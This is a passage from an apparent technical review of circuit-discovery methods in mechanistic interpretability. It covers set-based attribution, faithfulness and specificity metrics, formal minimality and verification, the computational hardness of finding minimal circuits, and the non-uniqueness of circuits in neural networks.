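Holding components fixed also blocks normal routes through the network. For example, the S-inhibition heads act by changing where the name movers attend, and much of that effect disappears if the name movers are held fixed as witnesses. No single choice of witnesses suits every head, so the method averages over many random choices. Each draw patches some components, holds some of those downstream fixed and lets the rest respond. The average is called the witness-integrated set effect, or WISE.

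The averaging comes from Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues' *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026). They proved that, under certain conditions, this kind of score is never zero for an actual cause.

Patching several components at once partly serves the same purpose, because a backup head can't take over for the main head when both are in M.

### JuntaLearner, from large sets to small ones

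There are far too many sets to test them all, so JuntaLearner learns which ones are worth testing:

1. Give every head an inclusion score of zero and choose a large set size k.
2. Add random noise to the scores and take the k highest heads as a set. Do this several times to get several sets.
3. For each set, choose a fixed share of the downstream heads as witnesses. The share can be zero.
4. Patch each whole set with corrupted values and measure how much the logit difference falls.
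5. Use gradients to adjust the inclusion scores so that sets with larger effects become more likely.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the top heads stop changing or the steps for this size run out. Then reduce k and continue with the same scores.
7. Rank the heads by the gradients recorded during training.

For GPT-2 small, the default set sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1. Large sets can reveal effects that appear only when several heads fail together. Smaller sets then separate the heads that matter from those that shared a set with them.

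Although the search works from large sets to small ones, a researcher can use its ranking to build up a circuit of any size by adding heads from the highest-ranked down. The five highest heads form one circuit, and the ten highest form another that contains it. However, the best circuits of different sizes don't always nest, since the best pair of heads may not include the best single head.

The last step relies on engineering choices that don't follow from the definition of WISE. The final inclusion scores rank heads poorly because the training algorithm rescales each head's updates, so a head with a large effect can end up with the same score as one with a small but steady effect. JuntaLearner instead rescales the gradients at every step, limits each head's contribution to three times its typical size, and ranks heads by their total contributions over all the steps. A head with contributions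 of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0 therefore gets 0.6 instead of 2.3, and ranks below a head that contributes 0.3 every time. This prevents one lucky draw from deciding the ranking, but it could also undervalue a head that matters only in a few combinations.

The computation needed for training depends on the number of training steps, sets and prompts, not the number of heads. On Llama 3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, training took 14–16 minutes on the slowest task, while patching every head separately took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models in the study, training was two to eight times slower than patching.

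### Matryoshka attribution

Matryoshka attribution also learns one score per component, but it trains them by keeping a set and corrupting everything else. At each step, Arora and colleagues pick a random number k between 1 and one less than the number of components. Component i, with score s_i, gets the mask

α_i = σ(s_i + c)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and c is whatever value makes the masks add up to k. As in Edge Pruning, the mask mixes the component's current value with its corrupted one, and gradient descent adjusts the scores to preserve the original behaviour.

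With scores of 2, 0 and −2, the masks are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for k = 2. Raising k raises every mask without changing the order, so each larger circuit contains the smaller ones. Earlier mask methods need a separate run for each circuit size. Arora and colleagues ran two of them at many sizes, which took about 50 times as much computation and still produced worse circuits.

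The method was tested on MIB's 12 combinations of model and task, then on smaller components, such as neurons and learned features, in Llama 3.1-8B. It had the highest CPR for every type of component. Because CPR rewards overshoot, the tests also measured how often the right answer stayed ahead of the wrong one, with more weight on small circuits. By that measure, the method beat integrated gradients for some types of component and was slightly behind for others.

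### Checks beyond faithfulness

Even if a circuit is faithful, the rest of the network may be able to support the behaviour too, so Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues add a measure of necessity called kill:

kill = (intact score − score with the circuit corrupted) / (intact score − score with all heads corrupted)

A kill value of 1 means that corrupting the circuit does as much damage as corrupting every head. Kill can exceed 1, and the earlier figures for the 26-head circuit would give 4.75 / 3.68 = 1.29. The test holds no witnesses, so backups outside the circuit can still take over and lower the value.

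A circuit can also have a high kill value because it contains heads that every task needs. Net subtracts the damage to other tasks:

net = min(1, kill) − average over other tasks of max(0, kill on that task)

If kill is 0.8 on the target task and 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.1 on four other tasks, the average damage to those four is 0.1 and net is 0.7. The −0.1 counts as zero in the average, so improving one task can't offset harm to another.

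The circuit recognition score (CRS) summarises any of these measures over a range of circuit sizes. It caps each value at 1 and averages over circuit size on a logarithmic scale, so going from 1% to 2% of the heads counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. This can change which ranking of heads scores higher. On verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, one ranking recovered the behaviour with very small circuits, while another recovered nothing until the circuit included about 1% of the heads, and then overshot. The second ranking scored slightly higher on CPR (1.01 against 0.94), but the first scored clearly higher on CRS (0.76 against 0.59).

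### Results on three models

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues compared methods on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1-8B. The five tasks were name completion, verb agreement, two-digit addition, repeated sequences and keeping track of which object is in which box. These are average CRS values over the 15 combinations:

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
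| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner performed almost the same as exact patching of single heads, which ignores interactions. Its advantage was clearer on Llama, where it beat every other attribution method on all three measures, averaged over tasks. The tuned version looks better partly because the researchers tried dozens of settings for most tasks and kept the one that scored highest on each measure.

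Scoring sets helped within JuntaLearner. According to a statistical model fitted to 572 training configurations, shrinking the set size gives better circuits than testing single heads throughout, on every language model and measure. Holding all the eligible witnesses lowered all three measures on GPT-2 small and Llama, while on Qwen3 it raised net but lowered the other two. Blocking normal routes through the network may cancel out much of the benefit of holding witnesses. The default settings for all three models use no witnesses, so the reversal of the name-mover ranking doesn't explain JuntaLearner's results.

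Each method did best on the kind of test it was trained for. JuntaLearner's default settings beat Matryoshka attribution on kill in 12 of 15 combinations and on net in 13, but lost on faithfulness in 8. On MIB, JuntaLearner's circuits stayed far closer to the full model's behaviour as measured by CMD, while Matryoshka attribution recovered more of the behaviour with small circuits.

### Consistency and specificity

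Net compares the damage a circuit does to different tasks, but a circuit may also vary between examples of a single task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both the damage across tasks and the variation between examples, using six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They scored components with EAP-IG and with RelP, and kept the top 10% for each of 1,000 examples. A task's circuit contained every component that appeared in at least half of these individual circuits.

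Reuse is the average share of an individual circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average loss when another task's circuit is removed.

| Components | Median reuse, EAP-IG | Median reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
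| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and whole MLP layers are consistent but hardly specific, since removing another task's circuit harms performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits are specific, but few neurons recur from one example to the next. Circuits of learned features in Gemma-2 2B resembled neuron circuits in both respects. Several neurons may do similar work, and the model may use different ones for different examples, so low reuse doesn't necessarily mean that it solves each example differently.

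The choice of scoring method also affected the circuits, sometimes more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23% on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

MLP layers account for much of the overlap between tasks. In Llama 3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers. JuntaLearner's main experiments avoid this overlap by considering only attention heads. Even on MIB, where its circuits could include MLP layers, the researchers left those layers out when calculating kill and net. On name completion in GPT-2 small, corrupting the first MLP layer alone destroyed every task. JuntaLearner's net scores therefore apply only to attention heads, and a circuit that included the MLP layers those heads rely on would probably be much less specific.

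## Circuits with proofs, and what the search for the smallest one costs

None of the methods so far can guarantee that a circuit is as small as possible, or that it stays faithful on untested inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) work out when such guarantees are possible and test them on small image networks. The proofs take a lot of computation, and finding the smallest circuit is intractable in general. Even a perfect search might not reveal which circuit a network uses, because many different circuits can pass the same test.

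### Four kinds of minimality

Hadad and colleagues define four kinds of minimal circuit, from weakest to strongest. Each must pass a test that gives only a yes or no answer to whether the circuit is faithful.

- A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one component whose removal makes it fail.
- A locally minimal circuit fails if it loses any single component.
- A subset-minimal circuit fails if it loses any group of components, whatever the group's size.
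- A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest components of any faithful circuit in the network.

Their example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components. Its output is the XOR of all six components, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1.

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₆ | 0 |

Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the network always outputs x₂. A circuit passes the test if it also outputs x₂ for every input.

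| Circuit | Strongest kind it satisfies | Why it isn't the next kind |
|---|---|---|
| All six components | Quasi-minimal | It still works without v₆ |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | Locally minimal | It still works without both v₂ and v₃ |
| v₂, v₄ | Subset-minimal | v₁ alone is smaller |
| v₁ | Cardinally minimal | – |

Hadad and colleagues use the first five components as their quasi-minimal example, but that circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output.

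On this network, greedy removal deletes v₆ and then can't delete any other single component, so it returns five components when one is enough. Changing the order doesn't help. Greedy growth would succeed immediately, because v₁ alone is right on every input and each of the others is right on only half.

Ordinary neurons can cause the same problem. Another example in the paper outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for x between 0 and 1. Setting either ReLU to zero changes the output, but setting both to zero does not. With *m* such pairs, greedy removal keeps all 2*m* + 1 components, although one would be enough. Language models also contain components that partly cancel, such as the name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

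### Tests that larger circuits can't fail

A test is monotonic if adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. The XOR test isn't monotonic, because v₁ passes alone but v₁ and v₂ fail together.

With a monotonic test, a single pass of greedy removal always ends in a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the search returns a circuit C, but a smaller circuit S inside C also passes. Pick a component c that is in C but not in S. The search kept c because removing it made the circuit at that point fail. But that circuit still contained all of S without c, so a monotonic test would have passed it, which is a contradiction. Therefore, no such S exists.

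A monotonic test also lets a growing search continue safely after its circuit first passes. The search can add components in large batches, then remove the surplus in a single sweep. If it adds components one at a time and stops as soon as the circuit passes, the circuit is at least quasi-minimal, since it failed without the last addition. But monotonicity doesn't help the search choose which components to add. In the AND case, A and B each fail alone, so a yes-or-no test can't distinguish either of them from an irrelevant component.

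Ordinary faithfulness measures aren't monotonic because some components suppress the behaviour, at least within an incomplete circuit. In the off-by-one addition circuit in Gemma-2 9B, adding head 36.6 lowered faithfulness from 89% to 82%. A test with an 85% threshold would accept the smaller circuit and reject the larger one.

Hadad and colleagues describe a stricter test that is monotonic under certain conditions. The circuit must match the network on every input in some continuous range, while the components outside the circuit take any values they could have on inputs from a second range. The test is monotonic if

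- the second range includes the first, and
- any values that components can take on separate inputs can also occur together on a single input.

Adding a component to the circuit replaces its ablation value with its real value. Under these conditions, the real value was already one of the possible ablation values, so the proof for the smaller circuit already covers that case.

The ReLU example shows why the second condition matters. The two ReLUs always have the same value, so they cancel even when both take their values from another input. If the test could set one to 0.9 and the other to 0.1, ablating both would change the output by 0.8. The circuit containing only x would then fail, so it would no longer be an example of a small passing circuit inside a larger failing one.

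This condition is very hard to meet. One layer's activations determine the next layer's, so values from two different inputs usually can't occur together. The proof of subset-minimality may therefore not strictly apply to ordinary networks with several layers.

### Finding the smallest circuit through blocking sets

A blocking set is a group of components that includes at least one component from every circuit that passes the test. If the test is monotonic, running it once is enough to check whether a group is a blocking set, because if the full network fails without the group, every smaller circuit without it fails too.

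A and B are each a blocking set in the AND case, but in the OR case only the pair {A, B} is. A list of blocking sets can therefore reveal backups, even though the smallest circuit contains only one branch of an OR.

Every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each blocking set. Conversely, any circuit that does so is faithful, because if it weren't, all the components outside it would form a blocking set that shares no component with it. So the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set that includes at least one component from every blocking set. This is called a minimum hitting set.

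Hadad and colleagues use this to search for the smallest circuit:

1. Remove each component from the full network in turn, and record those whose removal makes it fail.
2. Find the smallest set that includes something from every blocking set recorded so far.
3. If this set passes the test, return it as the smallest faithful circuit.
4. Otherwise, test the removal of pairs and then triples, skipping groups that contain a known blocking set. Repeat steps 2 and 3 after each group size.

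Suppose a network has components P, Q, R, S and T. Removing components one at a time finds one blocking set, {P}, so every faithful circuit has at least one component. Removing pairs finds two more, {Q, R} and {R, S}. The smallest set that includes a component from each blocking set is {P, R}, so a faithful circuit needs at least two components. If {P, R} is faithful, the search is over. If it isn't, {Q, S, T} must also be a blocking set, and a faithful circuit needs at least three components.

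The search therefore gives a lower bound on circuit size even if it stops early. Hadad and colleagues tried it on an MNIST network with layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons, stopping after groups of three. The 34 neurons form 561 pairs and 5,984 triples, though the search can skip some of these. The tests for one group size don't depend on one another, so the researchers ran 14 at a time.

The experiment used 50 images, one per search. The circuits from greedy removal were never smaller than the lower bound and sometimes matched it. Some of the sets from step 2 also passed the test. If the test is monotonic, those circuits are the smallest possible.

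### Checking every input in a range

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a range. It does this by calculating bounds. For example, if x is between 0.2 and 0.4, ReLU(2x − 0.3) must be between 0.1 and 0.5, so one calculation covers infinitely many inputs. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the verifier can split the problem into cases, such as one where a ReLU is on and one where it is off.

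Verifiers normally check a single network. To compare a circuit with the full network, Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of it into one larger network with a shared input. In the copy, every component outside the circuit is zero. The verifier then has to prove that

|circuit's logit − full network's logit| ≤ δ

for every input within ε of a given image. The logits are those of the correct class, and "within ε" means that no pixel changes by more than ε. For MNIST, δ was 2 and ε was 0.01. Greedy removal deletes a component only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit meets this condition.

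Hadad and colleagues compared this with an ordinary removal search that checks the same condition only on the original images. Each search used three images. They came from a single class except in the runway task, where a network that helps aircraft taxi predicts a number instead of a class. They then used the verifier to check whether the ordinary circuits were robust, meaning that they met the condition over the whole range:

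| Images | Components in network | Ordinary circuit: size | Ordinary circuits that were robust | Ordinary search: time | Verified circuit: size | Verified search: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Runways | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

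The components are neurons for MNIST and filters for the other three. All the verified circuits were robust, as expected, because the search rejects any deletion it can't prove safe. The more informative result is that robustness required only about one to three extra components on average.

The comparison makes ordinary searches look worse than they need to. The ordinary search checked only three images, and adding a few slightly altered copies might have caught many of the failures with little extra computation. A circuit also counts as not robust if it breaks the limit at a single point in the range, even if the predicted digit stays the same. When the predicted class only had to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the ordinary MNIST circuits were robust. They averaged 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 for the verified circuits.

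The guarantee covers only tiny changes to particular images, not handwritten digits in general. When ε rose to 0.05, none of the ordinary MNIST circuits were robust, and the verified ones grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons.

In another experiment, Hadad and colleagues gave the components outside the circuit values from inputs within ε of the original image, rather than zeros. This ablation is very mild, because the ablated components keep almost their normal values and still carry most of the information about the digit. When ε fell from 0.01 to 0.005, the average verified MNIST circuit shrank from 17.0 neurons to 11.3. In one later search for the smallest circuit, which also used nearby values, even an empty circuit passed, and the researchers excluded it. These circuits show which components must respond to small changes in the image, and these may differ from the components the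 network needs to recognise the digit.

The MNIST network has 10,479 parameters, while GPT-2 small has more than 100 million. Verification can take exponentially long in the worst case, and transformers are difficult for current verifiers. The certificates of Anani and colleagues don't need a verifier, but they guarantee only that a circuit is stable when the example images change, not that it matches the network.

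### Why no fast search can always find the smallest circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the work needed to find a circuit grows with the size of the network. They considered circuits of neurons that reproduce the network's output when all other neurons are removed.

Deciding whether such a circuit exists with at most *u* neurons is NP-complete, even for a single input. The proof turns a known hard problem into a circuit search. The known problem is to find *k* people who all know one another, given a list of who knows whom. Adolfi and colleagues build a network with a neuron for each person and a neuron for each pair who know each other. A pair's neuron fires only if both people's neurons are in the circuit, and the output fires only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons fire.

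For k = 4, the circuit needs at least six pair neurons. Four people can supply six pairs only if they all know one another. With one input and one output neuron, a circuit of 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 neurons therefore exists only if the group contains four such people. A fast method for finding small circuits would solve the original problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe no method can do that.

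This network has only four layers, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks. It is probably harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input. Checking a proposed circuit on one input takes a single run, but checking it on all inputs is itself a hard problem because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially.

Accepting a slightly larger circuit doesn't avoid the problem either. Adolfi and colleagues show that no fast method can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or get as close as we like in percentage terms. Three kinds of method that allow occasional errors or delays also fail. These results rely on standard conjectures and don't rule out a method that always finds a circuit within some larger factor, such as twice the smallest size.

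Several related problems are hard too, including finding the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the output, finding the smallest set to patch, and counting how many small circuits exist. Checking whether a behaviour survives the removal of any *k* neurons from a chosen group is also hard in general, but manageable for a small group, since ten neurons have only 1,024 subsets.

These are all worst-case results, so they show that some networks are very hard to search but don't show whether GPT-2 is one of them. Trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests that they don't.

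### A quasi-minimal circuit in a few tests

Quasi-minimal circuits are much easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues put the components in some order and consider a chain of circuits that starts empty and adds one component at a time until it reaches the full network. The empty circuit fails and the full network passes, so somewhere along the chain a circuit that fails must be followed by one that passes. Binary search finds such a place:

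1. Test the circuit halfway between one that fails and a larger one that passes.
2. If it passes, use it as the new passing circuit. If it fails, use it as the new failing one.
3. Repeat until the two circuits differ by a single component.

The passing circuit is quasi-minimal, because it fails without that component. The search takes at most 8 tests for the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, and at most 15 for its 32,491 edges. If the test is monotonic, the chain switches from failing to passing only once, so the search finds the smallest passing circuit in the chain. The method also works if the test isn't monotonic, but the chain may then switch several times, and the search might miss a smaller circuit that passes.

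The order of the components matters a great deal because if an essential one comes last, the circuit has to include everything before it. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using gradients to choose the order, which amounts to scoring the whole network and then using binary search to find the cutoff.

Stronger kinds of minimality take more tests. For the 34 neurons in the MNIST network, the worst cases are:

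| Kind of minimality | Method | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Binary search | 6 |
| Subset-minimal, if the test is monotonic | One pass of greedy removal | 34 |
| Locally minimal | Repeated passes of greedy removal | about 600 |
| Cardinally minimal, if the test is monotonic | Blocking sets of every size | about 17 billion |

If the test isn't monotonic, no one knows whether a fast method can always find a subset-minimal circuit, even for one input. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is best suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why its results can contain unnecessary components and vary so much between tasks and settings.

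### Many circuits that pass the same test

A network may contain other minimal circuits besides the smallest one. In the six-component XOR network, 16 of the 64 possible circuits output x₂ on every input. Five of these are subset-minimal: v₁ alone, and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. The pairs compute x₂ in a different way from v₁, and the test can't show which way the network "really" uses.

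Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem in trained networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 circuits that were right on every example. For each one, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the neurons' activations. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average.

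They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed the neurons' activations and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, with 159 matches in total, so changing activations didn't single out one explanation either.

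As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers counted only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

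These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Some of the 85 circuits may be larger versions of others, as with the 16 XOR circuits, of which only five are subset-minimal. The circuits also ran in isolation, so some may work only when the rest of the network is absent. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for leaving each component out, which would exclude some of these circuits. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit is enough, because a completely different explanation shouldn't be rejected just for using one more neuron.

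Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the circuit. Several circuits may be equally useful for predicting or changing a network's behaviour, but they can't all be correct accounts of how it works if they contradict one another. Adolfi and colleagues point out that redundancy, by increasing the number of circuits, can make one easier to find but also makes each one less informative.

### Do language models have the same problem?

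We may not learn much about language models from networks with a handful of neurons. Chen, Jin and colleagues therefore looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small, where they found the two name-completion circuits that share only 96 edges. They went on to find 20 circuits for the task, and the set of edges shared by all of them kept shrinking as they found more. They also argue mathematically that large models should contain many faithful circuits with little overlap, because the number of possible circuits grows so quickly with model size.

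The first two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Two random sets of those sizes would share only about 46 edges, but the circuits share about twice that many, despite a penalty for sharing. The paper describes this overlap as close to chance, but it may mean that some edges are harder to replace than others, even if none is indispensable.

Bayat Makou and colleagues draw a different conclusion. They treat their 75 copying circuits as routes for one computation because the circuits were largely interchangeable. To check that their tests could detect different computations, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. In six models where ablation had already confirmed that the two rules used different components, the circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and function.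 The tests can therefore detect a large difference, but they could still miss small ones or differences between token positions.

For practical use, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. This gives a more stable circuit, but it can discard both branches of an OR if different runs find different equivalent routes.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measures non-uniqueness directly in pretrained language models from three families. It takes the group of neurons that studies would normally report as the circuit for a question and tests every subset of it. These tests often found alternative circuits for uncertain answers, but less often for confident ones. Non-uniqueness may therefore be less of a problem for behaviours that a model performs reliably. However, in one experiment zero ablation and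 resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons, so the choice of ablation can also determine which circuits seem to work.
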